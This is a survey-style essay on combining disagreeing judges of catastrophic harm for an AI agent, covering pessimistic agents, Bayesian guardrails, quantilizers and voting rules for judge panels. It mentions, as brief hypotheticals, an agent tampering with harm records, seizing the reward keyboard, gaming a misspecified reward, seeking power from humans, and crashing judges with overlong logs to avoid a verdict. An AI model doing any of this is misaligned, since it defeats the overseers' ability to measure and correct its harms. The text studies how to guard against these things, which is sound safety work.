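2. It makes a shortlist, starting with the heaviest model and adding the next heaviest until the total weight is above a fixed share β.
3. For every policy, it finds the lowest expected future reward according to any model on the shortlist.
4. It follows the policy for which this lowest value is highest, unless it hands the decision to a mentor.

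Suppose the water agent has found contamination and has three models of the old main. The last two columns give each plan's value under each model.

| World-model | Weight | Flush | Close |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The pipe is sound | 70% | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The pipe is corroded | 26% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| The pipe is about to burst | 4% | 0 | 0.4 |

Flushing has the higher weighted average, 0.68 against 0.50. With β at 60%, the shortlist contains only the first model, and the agent also prefers to flush. With β at 95%, the shortlist contains the first two models. The lowest value is then 0.2 for flushing and 0.5 for closing the main, so the agent prefers to close it.

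An agent like this has little reason to try anything new, so it would learn slowly by itself. The mentor, who may be human, explores for it. To decide whether to ask for help, the agent draws one world-model and one model of the mentor at random according to their weights, then calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. If this value exceeds the agent's own pessimistic value by more than a random margin, the mentor chooses the next action. The mentor also takes over if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of asking for help falls to zero.

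Their main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Take any event E that a computer could recognise from the history within certain limits of time and memory. Let w be the starting weight of the true world-model. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c · w)

where c depends on the event. The proof uses an imaginary twin of the true model. The twin makes exactly the same predictions until E happens, and after that it predicts zero reward forever. Its starting weight is c times that of the true model. As long as E has not happened, the two models explain the data equally well, so the ratio between their weights stays at c. The weight of the true model is also unlikely to collapse, since the chance that it ever falls to one hundredth of its starting value is at most 1%. If β is close enough to 1,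 the twin therefore remains on the shortlist. Any plan that causes E at the next step then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent picks a better plan or asks the mentor.

The agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If the true model starts with a weight of 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping the chance of failure within 1% requires β to be at least 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor choose the actions for a long time before the agent takes over could raise the true model's weight. They also say that the agent is practical only with very simple sets of models.

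The theorem is attractive here because nobody has to describe E. A and C call different events catastrophes, but with a high enough β the agent will probably avoid being the first to cause either, so the designer needn't decide between them. However, the theorem applies to harmless new events just as it does to disasters, and it protects only against an event's first occurrence. If the agent's history already contains a short outage, perhaps one that the mentor caused, the theorem doesn't protect against another.

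### Bengio and colleagues' bound on harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* applies a similar idea to a guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action and blocks it if the chance of harm is too high. To explain why averaging predictions can fail, Bengio and colleagues imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the available data equally well. One unknown member has the correct theory. Averaging gives each member an equal vote, which works badly if the correct member is in the minority.

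Suppose nine of ten committee members predict a 0.1% chance of harm from flushing a main and the tenth predicts 8%. The average is 0.89%, which is within a 1% limit, but if the tenth member is right, the true chance is eight times that limit. The highest prediction, however, can never be lower than the correct member's.

Real theories are not equally plausible, and taking the maximum over every conceivable theory would block everything, so Bengio and colleagues keep only credible ones. They rank the theories by their probability given the data, and keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. Here is an example with four theories.

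| Theory | Probability | Share of the running total | Predicted chance of harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 60% | 100% | 0.1% |
| Second | 30% | 33% | 0.5% |
| Third | 8% | 8.2% | 4% |
| Fourth | 2% | 2% | 50% |

With α at 0.1, the guardrail keeps the first two theories and estimates a 0.5% chance of harm. Lowering α to 0.05 adds a third theory and raises the estimate to 4%. Lowering it to 0.01 adds the fourth and raises the estimate to 50%. The weighted average is about 1.5%, so a guardrail with a large α can be less cautious than one that uses the average.

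The guarantee requires a small α. Let ε be the highest probability of the bound failing that the designer will accept. If α is less than ε times the true theory's prior probability, then with probability at least 1 − ε, the true chance of harm never exceeds the guardrail's estimate for any action. For example, if the true theory's prior probability is one in a thousand and ε is 5%, α must be below 0.00005.

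A simpler result holds if every data point comes independently from the same distribution. The guardrail then needs only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, and after enough data, the harm that theory predicts is at least as great as the true harm. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough. Independence is also an unrealistic assumption, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, because an agent's actions change what it observes.

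### The exploding bandit

They tested these guardrails in a simulated game with ten levers, or "arms". Each arm has ten yes-or-no features, which the agent can see. A hidden list marks some features as valuable, and an arm's average reward is the number of valuable features it has. The agent learns about the list from the rewards, which include random noise. If a single reward exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. Otherwise the episode lasts up to 25 steps. The threshold is roughly the average reward expected from the best arm, so the most profitable arms are also the most dangerous.

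The researchers ran 10,000 episodes with each guardrail. They compared the two theorem-based versions with one that averaged over the theories and an idealised one that was given the true theory. Each guardrail blocked an arm when its estimated chance of an explosion was above a chosen limit. With a small enough limit, the idealised guardrail allowed almost no explosions, but with a limit of 10%, explosions were common even with that guardrail. An agent that took a 10% risk at each of 25 steps would have about a 93% chance of blowing up the machine.

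The credible-set guardrail's performance depended heavily on α. When α was close to 1, the guardrail blocked little and the machine often exploded. When α was close to 0, it blocked nearly everything, so explosions were rare and reward was low. At values in between, it performed much like plain averaging, sometimes with more explosions and lower reward, and sometimes with fewer explosions and higher reward. The guardrail based on the simpler theorem was about as conservative as the credible-set version with a small α, although the game breaks that theorem's assumptions.

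There are 1,024 possible hidden lists and the agent starts by treating them as equally likely, so a 95% guarantee requires α to be below about 0.00005. At larger values of α, the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem promised, but the overestimates were mostly for safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk. In this game, guarding against the worst case reliably protected the agent only at settings that left it little to do. The game was also an easy test in one respect, because everyone knew exactly what counted as harm.

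### When no data can single out the true judge

Both methods take the worst case over theories of the world, such as whether a pipe is sound or corroded. These theories predict different observations, so the wrong ones tend to lose weight as data arrives. But if A and C differ only in their values, measuring the water won't favour one judge's standard over the other's.

Bengio and colleagues discuss two theories of what the harm variable means. In the first, it is 1 when harm has occurred, and in the second, it is 1 when somebody has recorded harm. As long as the records are accurate, the two theories make the same predictions, so the data doesn't change the ratio of their probabilities. If the records fail, the data favours the second theory, which is wrong. With a small enough α, the credible set very probably contains both theories until the records first fail. If the first theory also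 counts tampering with the records as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper.

Cohen and Hutter make a similar argument about reward. Their agent might be unsure whether its reward tracks the operators' satisfaction or the number somebody types on a keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models on its shortlist gains nothing by seizing the keyboard, because that would not satisfy the operators. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as a plausible motivation, not a settled result.

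Evaluators can also look for actual harm. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) compares two judges. The first is a language model that reads an agent's instructions, tool calls and final message. The second is a system that never sees that record and inspects the files or web pages the agent worked on. The paper's "union" verdict counts a case as harmful if either judge does. For the water supply, the second judge would take its own samples, which would expose a false log but would not settle a difference in values.

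The worst-case method still provides protection when A, B and C apply different standards. If the three standards start with equal probabilities, each remains at one third even after observations of the water have made the facts clear. Their shares of the running total are 100%, 50% and 33%, so all three stay in the credible set for any α up to one third, and the guardrail uses the harshest. However, the method can't be expected to identify the correct standard eventually, because the theorem behind that expectation assumes that different theories predict different data, and these three standards don't.

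Adding human verdicts to the data doesn't solve this. If A labels a thousand short outages as harmless, C's standard will fit the labels badly and drop out of the set, although nobody has shown that C is wrong. The system has learned what people recorded as a catastrophe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a predictor that would treat most texts as claims by particular people, not as facts about the world. A verdict from A would then be evidence of what A said, which should help the predictor to tell harm from records of harm. But this approach also requires every statement the predictor assesses to be true or false, and it is doubtful whether "forty mild illnesses were a catastrophe" is either.

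Bengio and colleagues' theorem bounds the risk according to the true theory. If no judge's standard is the true one, the designer can still say that no judge in the set finds a risk above the limit, but this follows from taking the maximum over the judges and does not depend on the theorem. The reason to care about this guarantee then has to be moral, for example that it is wrong to expose people to a risk they have good grounds to reject.

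### A separate limit for each judge

A designer who knows who the judges are can train an agent to satisfy all of them by giving each one a constraint. Researchers on constrained reinforcement learning already work with several costs at once, such as collisions and energy use. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give each cost its own limit:

E[S_j] ≤ d_j, for every j

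If S_j is judge j's score and all the limits are equal, this is the worst-judge version of the expectation constraint. The limits can also differ, which a single maximum does not allow.

In the water example, judges A, B and C give policy P average scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.06. They give Q 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027, and all three give R 0.005. With a limit of 0.01 for each judge, A accepts all three policies but B and C accept only R. Adding the judges' scores to the reward as penalties would not guarantee this result, since a policy could offset a very bad score from one judge with more reward or better scores from the others. Li and colleagues give the same reason for keeping safety out of the objectives.

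While it is still learning, their algorithm overestimates costs, which makes it avoid policies that might break a limit, and overestimates rewards, which makes it explore. With high probability, no policy that it tries ever breaks a limit. This guarantee requires knowing in advance a policy that stays strictly below every limit, and that policy's costs. Without that knowledge, the algorithm breaks the limits at first, but the total violation stays below a constant however long it learns. Even then, such a policy must exist. With limits of 0.005, R's costs would equal all three limits, so the method would not apply if P, Q and R were the only policies. And if one judge objects to closing a main and another to leaving it open, there may be no acceptable policy.

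Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, generalise this to infinitely many possible standards. Each standard is a utility function that grades a policy on how often it visits each situation and takes each action. They seek the policy whose worst score across a chosen set of these functions is as good as possible. Their algorithm alternates between finding the worst function in the set and improving the policy against it. Constrained reinforcement learning is a special case in which the functions differ only in how heavily they penalise breaking each limit.

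The set is usually a ball containing every function within a user-chosen distance of an estimate. This suits small errors in one standard better than disagreements between people. Suppose the estimate is the average of A, B and C. A ball that allows each score to differ by up to 0.3 contains all three judges. It also contains a judge who scores clean running at 0.3, which none of them would do. That judge would count even a year in which nothing goes wrong as a partial catastrophe, and would give every policy an average score of at least about 0.3.

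### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer comes close to protecting against every judge without listing any of them. It starts with a base distribution γ over actions, for example how likely a human operator would be to choose each plan. It ranks the plans by expected utility, then picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to their probabilities under γ. A 0.1-quantilizer picks from the best 10%.

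Under the quantilizer, no plan is more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So by any judge's standard of harm that gives no negative scores, the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times the operators'. *New paper* (2015), a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, gives the factor as 10 for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 for a 0.01-quantilizer. If A thinks the operators have a 0.01% chance of causing a catastrophe and C thinks it is 0.1%, a 0.1-quantilizer has a risk of at most 0.1% according to A and 1% according to C. The designer doesn't need to know either judge's standard, but the bound gives no useful protection to a judge who already finds the operators unsafe.

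Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, shows how quantilization fits with maximin. Carey models the agent's true performance as its stated reward plus a hidden reward. The agent knows only that the operators don't score too badly on the hidden reward. Carey then asks which strategy has the best worst case across all the hidden rewards consistent with that knowledge.

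| What the hidden reward may be | Best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Harms unlimited, benefits limited | A quantilizer |
| Harms limited, benefits unlimited | Either imitate the operators or maximise the stated reward |
| Both unlimited | Imitate the operators exactly |

In the last case, any departure from the operators' behaviour can be disastrous. The agent may more often take an action that is terrible by the hidden standard, and less often take another action that the operators used to make up for it. Only exact imitation avoids this risk. A catastrophe judge's score has no hidden benefits, so the quantilizer's bound holds. However, the proof that no strategy does better allows harms of any size, so it doesn't directly cover scores capped at 1.

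Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with misleading rewards. In one, a hopping robot was supposed to travel forward but was rewarded for leaning forward, and an ordinary learner leaned over and fell. Quantilizers did better than ordinary learners on all three tasks. Compared with plain imitation, they did somewhat worse on two tasks and clearly better only on the hopping task with q at 0.01.

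Quantilizers handle long series of decisions poorly. An agent that quantilizes three steps separately with q at 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to 1,000 times as likely as the operators would. Ranking whole policies avoids this, but requires a base distribution over them. *Embedded Agency* (2019) asks where a trustworthy base distribution would come from and how to choose an acceptable level of risk. A designer who keeps lowering q will seem to get better performance each time, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

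### Who belongs in the set

The main objection to worst-case rules is that the result depends on which judges are in the set. If one judge considers chlorinated water a form of poisoning, every policy that chlorinates the supply counts as a certain catastrophe, even if a hundred moderate judges disagree. The axioms don't help choose the set, because Gilboa and Schmeidler derive it from a person's existing preferences and place no limit on which probabilities it may contain. In Carey's results, even the choice between imitating, quantilizing and maximising depends on which hidden rewards are possible.

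One could reply that every way of combining judges depends on who takes part. Two extra judges with A's standard were enough to reverse a majority vote on the long outage. Worst-case rules are immune to this kind of packing, because adding a copy of an existing judge doesn't change the result, but they are much more vulnerable to a single extreme judge.

The cut-offs β and α are a better answer because they exclude judges who are too implausible. The designer then has to give each judge a weight, which the worst-case rule was meant to avoid, but rough weights are enough. Changing C's probability from 20% to 45% would shift an average a lot, but it doesn't affect the worst case as long as C stays in the set. However, when a judge's weight is close to the cut-off, a tiny change in it can decide whether a policy counts as safe. When the dispute is about values, the weights come entirely from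 the designer's starting opinion.

The designer could use Fine's standard for precisifications to exclude judges without weighing them, admitting only those who accept the clear cases and respect the order of the harms. Somebody who calls a year of clean water a catastrophe would fail the first test, as would the odd members of Liu and colleagues' ball. This works as long as people agree on the clear cases, but the objector to chlorine presumably disagrees about them.

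Another option is to keep the extreme judge and compare each policy with the available policy that judge considers safest. This is the minimax regret rule, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, which Gilboa and Schmeidler distinguish from their own. If a judge puts the risk at 100% under every available policy, the regret for that judge is always zero, so the other judges' estimates determine the choice. But regret only ranks the available policies and can't show whether the best of them is safe. The ranking of two policies can also change when a third becomes available.

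## The case against settling the dispute by formula

Every method so far requires someone to choose a cut-off, a quota, a tail size or the members of the plausible set. Some researchers think no refinement of the judge could remove that choice, because the people who disagree about what is safe have different things to lose. In their view, a better formula only changes where those people disagree.

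*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) treats disputes over safety as a form of vagueness that mathematics alone can't resolve. It separates normative uncertainty, where a system has yet to learn something about its surroundings and more data helps, from normative indeterminacy, where more data doesn't help because the people concerned have never agreed on a standard.

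*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, examines a real dispute about a cut-off. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Rekognition, Amazon's facial recognition service, to compare photos of members of Congress with a set of arrest photos. It reported false matches, 40% of them people of colour, and concluded that the system was unsafe for uses such as law enforcement. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than Amazon recommends for such a high-risk task. The two sides could agree on how many false matches each threshold produces and still disagree about safety, because Amazon was asking whether the service does what its customers contracted for, while the ACLU was asking whether it protects people outside those contracts.

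Dobbe and colleagues match three existing responses in AI research to three theories of vagueness, and find each one partial.

| View of vagueness | Response in AI research | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a sharp boundary that nobody has found yet | Learn people's preferences from their behaviour | Behaviour may be hard to observe, or observing it may require surveillance |
| Some values share no common scale | Refuse to accept the system | It is unclear how refusal alone leads to anything better |
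| A word means what a community agrees it means | Measure whether outcomes are fair to different groups | Communities mean different things by "fair", so the question returns to the designers |

(The first row fits Williamson's epistemicism only loosely, since on his view watching people's behaviour wouldn't reveal the boundary.)

Dobbe and colleagues propose building channels for dissent into every stage of development. For the water supply, the town would first have to decide whose concerns count and still arrive at requirements that engineers can meet. The next step is choosing what the system represents. If no variable records which homes have a dialysis machine, residents need a chance to object before the design is fixed. Engineers then check the system both against its specification and in the town itself. Once it is running, people need a way to either leave or be heard, and residents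 can't easily leave a water supply. If objections persist, Dobbe and colleagues want the town to keep the option of not building the system.

No panel of judges can make up for something the system fails to represent. If the history never mentions the dialysis patients, neither a veto nor a worst-case rule can protect them. The proposal is weaker on how to settle a disagreement. One resident may object to adding chlorine and another to leaving it out, so somebody has to decide how many objections are enough to stop the project. That number is again a quota, and the theorems on combining judgments apply to it.

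Economists and lawyers know a similar problem from contracts, which can't provide for every event. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment (2018)* compares contracts with AI reward functions, which it considers unavoidably misspecified. Outside institutions fill the gaps in a contract, and the paper asks how to build AI that can also draw on such institutions.

### Whether anyone can specify harm completely

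Young (2025), in *What is Harm?*, argues that no specification can capture harm completely, whether it consists of written rules, labels or learned preferences. The argument has three premises:

1. There is a ground truth O that sorts every situation into harmful or not harmful.
2. O is external to the specification I, which tries to describe harm but doesn't define it.
3. If something is external to a specification, it contains information that the specification lacks.

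Let H(O) be the uncertainty, in bits, about the true verdicts before anyone reads the specification, and let I(O; I) be the amount of that uncertainty the specification removes. Young's theorem is

I(O; I) < H(O)

The proof is by contradiction. If the two quantities were equal, the specification would remove all the uncertainty, so the true verdicts would follow from it. But by the third premise, O contains information that the specification lacks.

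The argument rests almost entirely on its third premise. The gap between the two quantities is the uncertainty that remains after reading the specification, so saying that O contains missing information already assumes a gap. The fact that O is external doesn't guarantee one. Suppose each of the four histories in the water example is equally likely to be a catastrophe or not, independently of the others, so that H(O) is 4 bits. A list of the true verdicts on three of them removes 3 bits, and adding the fourth closes the gap, although the list still doesn't define catastrophe. Young's conclusion is plausible because nobody can list every history in the real world, and there may be no short rule that fits them all. But the conclusion then depends on how varied the world is, which information theory alone can't establish.

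Judges who differ in values may also reject the first premise because they doubt there is a single ground truth. Young suggests estimating H(O) from how much people disagree when labelling harm, but this measures the spread of opinion. If every labeller made the same mistake, the estimate would be zero. Young acknowledges that the framework could be extended to degrees of harm and competing value systems.

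A judge can still be useful despite these limits, and Young advises building systems that operate safely without a complete specification. Young likens the result to the halting problem. No program can decide, for every program, whether that program will ever stop, but a checker that may answer "don't know" can be right whenever it answers yes or no. Likewise, a judge who abstains on both kinds of outage lacks 2 of the 4 bits but can still say that policy R has a risk of exactly 0.5%.

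Young proposes I(O; I) / H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. This judge would score 0.5, but so would a judge who was sure about the two outages and had no idea whether a mass poisoning was a catastrophe. The measure is therefore a poor guide to safety.

An incomplete judge does need its "no" verdicts to be right, and the sceptics have a better case on this point. Young points out that people may recognise a kind of harm only after writing the rules, as when designers add emotional harm to a code of ethics for robots. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, adds that values change over time and that AI systems may help to change them. He would therefore assess a system against a target fixed in advance, since almost any bad result can be called unintended afterwards. That makes the judge's verdicts testable, but a "no" is then right only by the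 standard set at the start. Großmann does accept that narrow, well-specified goals are achievable under restricted conditions, and a rule against reopening a main before a clean test is probably one of them.

### Impossibility theorems about populations

Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, starts from population ethics, which compares futures containing different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no complete ranking of populations can satisfy certain sets of attractive conditions. The simplest set that Eckersley describes has four:

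- some equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare;
- making everybody better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse;
- if enough badly off people join a well-off group, it would be at least as good for everyone to share a level slightly above that of the badly off;
- if two populations are the same size and equal within themselves, the one with higher welfare is better.

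An example shows the conflict. Suppose a population of a million people at a welfare level of 100 satisfies the first condition. Raising them all to 101 and adding a vast number of people at level 1 doesn't make things worse. Moving everyone to level 2 is then at least as good, if the added group is large enough, and raising everyone from 2 to 3 is better. The vast population at 3 must therefore be better than the million at 100. But 3 is a very low level, so the first condition implies that the million are at least as good.

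Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to give up one of the conditions in a powerful system while people disagree about that choice. Learning a ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because any complete ranking breaks one of the conditions, however it was produced. He recommends objectives that are explicitly uncertain and proves how uncertain they have to be.

If the system may treat two populations as incomparable, it must leave at least two of the steps unsettled, because if only one were open, the others would settle it by transitivity. If the system instead assigns probabilities to complete rankings, every ranking breaks at least one condition, so the conditions' probabilities of being broken add up to at least 1. With n conditions, at least one therefore has a probability of at least 1/n of being broken, which is 25% for the four conditions here.

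These theorems concern rankings, and a yes-or-no judge doesn't rank one acceptable future above another. A judge who scores every history from 0 to 1 does rank them, and faces the problem if the agent can affect how many people will ever live. A water agent that runs for a year can hardly affect that number. Eckersley expects similar conflicts between almost any competing goals, such as freedom and wellbeing, but the theorems he sets out don't prove that.

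### How much the judges already agree on

Even if all of this is true, the dispute may be narrower than it looks. In *The Catastrophic Convergence Conjecture*, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner distinguishes catastrophes for agents with particular values from "objective" catastrophes, which destroy the ability of many different agents to get what they want. One tied shoe is a catastrophe for an agent that values only worlds where nobody has ever tied a shoe, while an asteroid strike is a catastrophe for nearly everyone.

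Turner thinks most human catastrophes are objective. People who still have resources, time and control over their future can usually build something they value, and a bad event in one place doesn't stop them from improving another. If Turner is right, judges can agree about the worst histories without agreeing about values. A mass poisoning ruins the plans of the brewer, the priest and the dialysis patient, which may be why A, B and C all score it at 1.

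One reader of the post objected that an asteroid strike also prevents torture, so it isn't bad by every standard people hold. Turner answered that a catastrophe needn't be the worst possible outcome. Another reader pointed out that an agent which avoided only objective catastrophes would still have a reason to take power from humans, and Turner replied that he didn't mean the concept as a target for optimisation. The agreed cases therefore belong on a catastrophe judge's list, but they can't be the whole list. The distinction also does little to settle the dispute between A and C over outages, which is more about how much weight to give a few people who may lose everything than about what people want.

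Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, surveys definitions for the largest disasters of all. Her test cases show where three of them part.

| Event | Premature extinction | Loss of much of the future's actual value | Permanent loss of much of its expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity dies out early | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A world dictatorship takes over, with a 1% chance of falling | No | Yes, unless it falls | Yes |
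| Helping somebody cross the road leads, unforeseeably, to such a dictatorship | No | Yes | No |
| A sadist tortures a vast number of people, then life returns to normal | No | Yes | No |

Greaves prefers the last definition, which counts an event as a catastrophe if the loss is a "large fraction" of the loss from immediate, painless extinction. She says that a "large fraction" could reasonably mean 90% or 50%. Suppose a dictatorship has a 30% chance of falling, after which the future would be as good as before, and otherwise the future is worth no more than extinction. The expected loss is 70% of the loss from extinction, which is a catastrophe if the cut-off is 50% but not if it is 90%.

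The cases that the definitions classify differently are mostly contrived. People disagree more seriously about extinction itself. Some give suffering so much weight, or think humans do so much harm to animals, that they doubt early extinction would be bad. Greaves expects even them to count some other events as catastrophes, such as a permanent totalitarian takeover, so a takeover of that kind may be the most widely accepted example.

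There is less agreement about smaller disasters. Stefánsson, in *Catastrophic Risk*, compares a train accident at Kaprun in Austria, which killed 155 people and which the regional governor called a catastrophe, with the 552 people who died on Austrian roads in a single year, which few would call one. He discusses three definitions:

- An outcome is a catastrophe if its value falls below a threshold. The answer for the road deaths then depends on whether they are one outcome or hundreds. A judge who reads the record of a whole year might well treat them as one.
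- A risk is more catastrophic than another if it has the same expected number of deaths but concentrates them in a less likely, larger event. A judge of single histories can't apply this definition, because it compares risks and a history doesn't include its own probability.
- A catastrophe is a harm so great and sudden that it seems to break with what came before. The train accident counts, and the road deaths don't.

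If a water agent poisoned 155 people slowly over a year, that could count as a catastrophe under the threshold definition but probably not under the last one. As before, the agreed core settles policy R but not P or Q.

### Acting without an agreed rule

The agent must act even if nobody settles the dispute. Eckersley considers this the largest difficulty for objectives that leave some options incomparable. He lists several responses, including doing nothing, asking a human, choosing at random and searching for a clearly better option, and calls none of them ideal. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, holds that conflicting values have no correct weights, but he agrees that a system must pick one policy when it acts. It can pick by a hidden weighting, an arbitrary tie-break or a human's decision. Each of these is a rule that makes some policies count as acceptable and others not.

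Dobbe and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on hard choices. She proposes that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) objects that she doesn't say which kind of AI she means, and that she assumes machines must be able to recognise hard choices as people do. Stopping could also cause harm, since it would leave a contaminated water main open. Not building the agent would leave the supply to human operators, who could also cause a catastrophe.

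Dobbe and colleagues would accept much of this. The 2019 version of their paper quotes the researcher Ben Green's remark that "to remain apolitical is itself a political stance". The need for some rule doesn't show that the designer should choose it, or that the choice should be permanent. Großmann discusses a proposal to align AI with principles that come from a fair process. He finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but notes that people would then have to agree on what makes a process fair.

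Spizzirri argues that rules become dangerous when they stop changing in response to what they govern. For most harms, a town can run the agent, listen to complaints and revise the rule. A catastrophe may leave no chance to revise it, so people have to object before the agent is put to use. Christiano's training procedure allows this because its judge also reads invented histories. Dialysis patients, for example, could object to a simulated outage before the agent controls a real valve.

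## How cut-offs and tie-breaking rules change which policies are safe

Somebody has to settle the details of any rule the agent acts under, such as the exact cut-off and what happens when a panel splits evenly. On one view, it is harmless for these choices to be arbitrary. There is nothing special about a speed limit of 50 km/h, but drivers need a number. On the opposing view, a policy shouldn't become safe because a designer moved the cut-off from 0.5 to 0.7 while the town's water stayed the same. How serious the problem is depends on the policy.

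### Moving the cut-off

Suppose a history counts as catastrophic when the three judges' average score reaches the cut-off. The average is 0.3 for the short outage, 0.6 for the long outage and 1 for the mass poisoning.

| Cut-off | Risk of P | Risk of Q | Risk of R | Policies within a 1% limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 10% | 3% | 0.5% | R |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3% | 0.5% | P and R |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0.5% | P, Q and R |

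Raising the cut-off lowers a policy's risk by the probability of histories with scores between the old and new cut-offs. Moving it from 0.35 to 0.55 changes nothing, because no history has a score in that range. Whether P and Q count as safe depends on the cut-off, because every history that goes wrong under them has a middling score. The result for R doesn't depend on the cut-off, although R would fail a risk limit of 0.1%.

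A smaller problem is whether a score of exactly 0.6 counts as a catastrophe. Q's risk is 3% if the cut-off is "at least" 0.6, but zero if it is "more than" 0.6. Tangri and Calliess count a run whose cost is exactly at the limit as safe. *Certified Safety Curation* (2026), which describes a way to learn safe behaviour from recorded runs, does the same. Almost no run hits the limit exactly when the cost is finely measured, as with battery power, but scores will often land on it when a judge scores in tenths or a panel counts votes.

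When the judge is a language model, the wording of its instructions also helps set the cut-off, which can't be read directly as a number. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) wrote 12 versions of a judge's instructions, all with the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each version to grade six models' answers to 400 harmful requests. Across the 12 versions, DeepSeek V3's measured rate of harmful answers ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%.

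Suppose a designer would accept any model with a rate of at most 10%. On Zhang's figures, GPT-4.1 and MiniMax M2 pass under all 12 wordings and DeepSeek V3 passes under none. Kimi K2.5 passes under six, Claude Sonnet 4.6 under three and GLM-5 under two. As in the water example, the choice of convention changes the result only for the middling cases. Zhang had no human labels to show which wording was the most accurate.

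### Judges who abstain or don't turn up

Suppose five judges read the record of the long outage. Two call it a catastrophe, one says it is not, and two abstain.

| Rule | Count | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority of votes cast | 2 of 3 | Catastrophe |
| Majority of all members | 2 of 5 | Not a catastrophe |
| Majority of all members, with abstentions counted as yes | 4 of 5 | Catastrophe |
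| Majority of votes cast, if at least four judges are present | 5 present, 2 of 3 | Catastrophe |
| Majority of votes cast, if at least four judges vote | Only 3 vote | No verdict |

All five rules are versions of majority rule, but Q's risk is 3%, zero or unsettled depending on which rule is used. The last two rows differ because a quorum can be a minimum number of members present or a minimum number who don't abstain, as *Measuring social consensus* (2024) explains.

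The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule argues that a voting rule is incomplete until it specifies what the majority is a majority of. In an example from his *Absolute Voting Rules* (2005), 40 members of a 100-member body vote yes, 20 vote no and 40 abstain or are absent. The proposal passes if it needs a majority, or even two thirds, of the votes cast. It fails if it needs a majority of all members, because abstentions and absences then have the same effect as no votes. Whom the rule counts can therefore matter more than whether the threshold is a half or two thirds.

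Counting abstentions as no protects the existing law in a parliament and the agent on a catastrophe panel, provided the panel votes on whether the outage was a catastrophe. If the five judges instead vote on whether it was *not* a catastrophe, only one says yes, so that proposal fails too. Neither verdict can win a majority of all members, so the designer's choice of default decides the outcome. Goodin and List (2003), in *Special Majorities Rationalized*, discuss an old complaint about such rules, that the default often couldn't win the required majority either. They conclude that privileging a default is arbitrary unless somebody can justify it.

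A quorum based on attendance also gives judges a reason to stay away. Suppose four of the five judges must be present. Three plan to vote yes, one plans to vote no and the fifth is ill. The panel finds a catastrophe by three votes to one if the dissenter attends, but has no quorum if the dissenter stays at home. *Majorities with a Quorum* (Laruelle and Valenciano, 2010) shows that this incentive exists under several rules that European parliaments use. It suggests requiring more yes votes than no votes and absentees combined, which makes staying away no better than voting no.

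An automated judge can fail to vote because it crashes or returns an answer that a program can't read. If an agent's logs are too long for two of the judges to process, the agent could prevent a verdict without persuading anybody. Laruelle and Valenciano's rule would help if the panel voted on whether the history was safe, because each missing answer would count against safety.

A panel can also give undecided judges a veto over any definite verdict. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) tested language models that judged whether evidence supported a claim, refuted it or was conflicting. In almost half of the cases where a panel wrongly gave a definite answer, one judge had voted "conflicting" but was outvoted. When a single "conflicting" vote could block a definite answer, the panel caught 89% of the conflicting cases, but its accuracy on the clear cases fell from 78% to 67%.

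### What a tie-break protects

Ties are common on small even panels. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) reports what happened when researchers removed one judge from a panel of three language models. The remaining two disagreed on 11% to 22% of items, depending on which judge had gone. Larger panels tie less often. Kohli found that nine judges tied on at most about 1% of items, and that reversing every tied verdict changed the panel's accuracy by no more than 0.7 percentage points. (An odd number of judges can still tie if there are three possible answers or if somebody abstains.)

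The usual ways to break a tie protect different things. Calling a tied case a catastrophe protects the residents, while calling it harmless protects the agent's freedom to act. Recording it as "undetermined" keeps the record accurate but leaves the decision to someone else. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) also considers asking more judges until the tie breaks, or choosing at random. Random choice favours neither verdict, but it can give identical histories different verdicts. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper on making altered language models safer, gives the largest of its three judge models the deciding vote, so that model's standard prevails in a tie. Such ties almost never arose, but relying on one judge throughout could erase or reverse the measured safety gain for some of the altered models.

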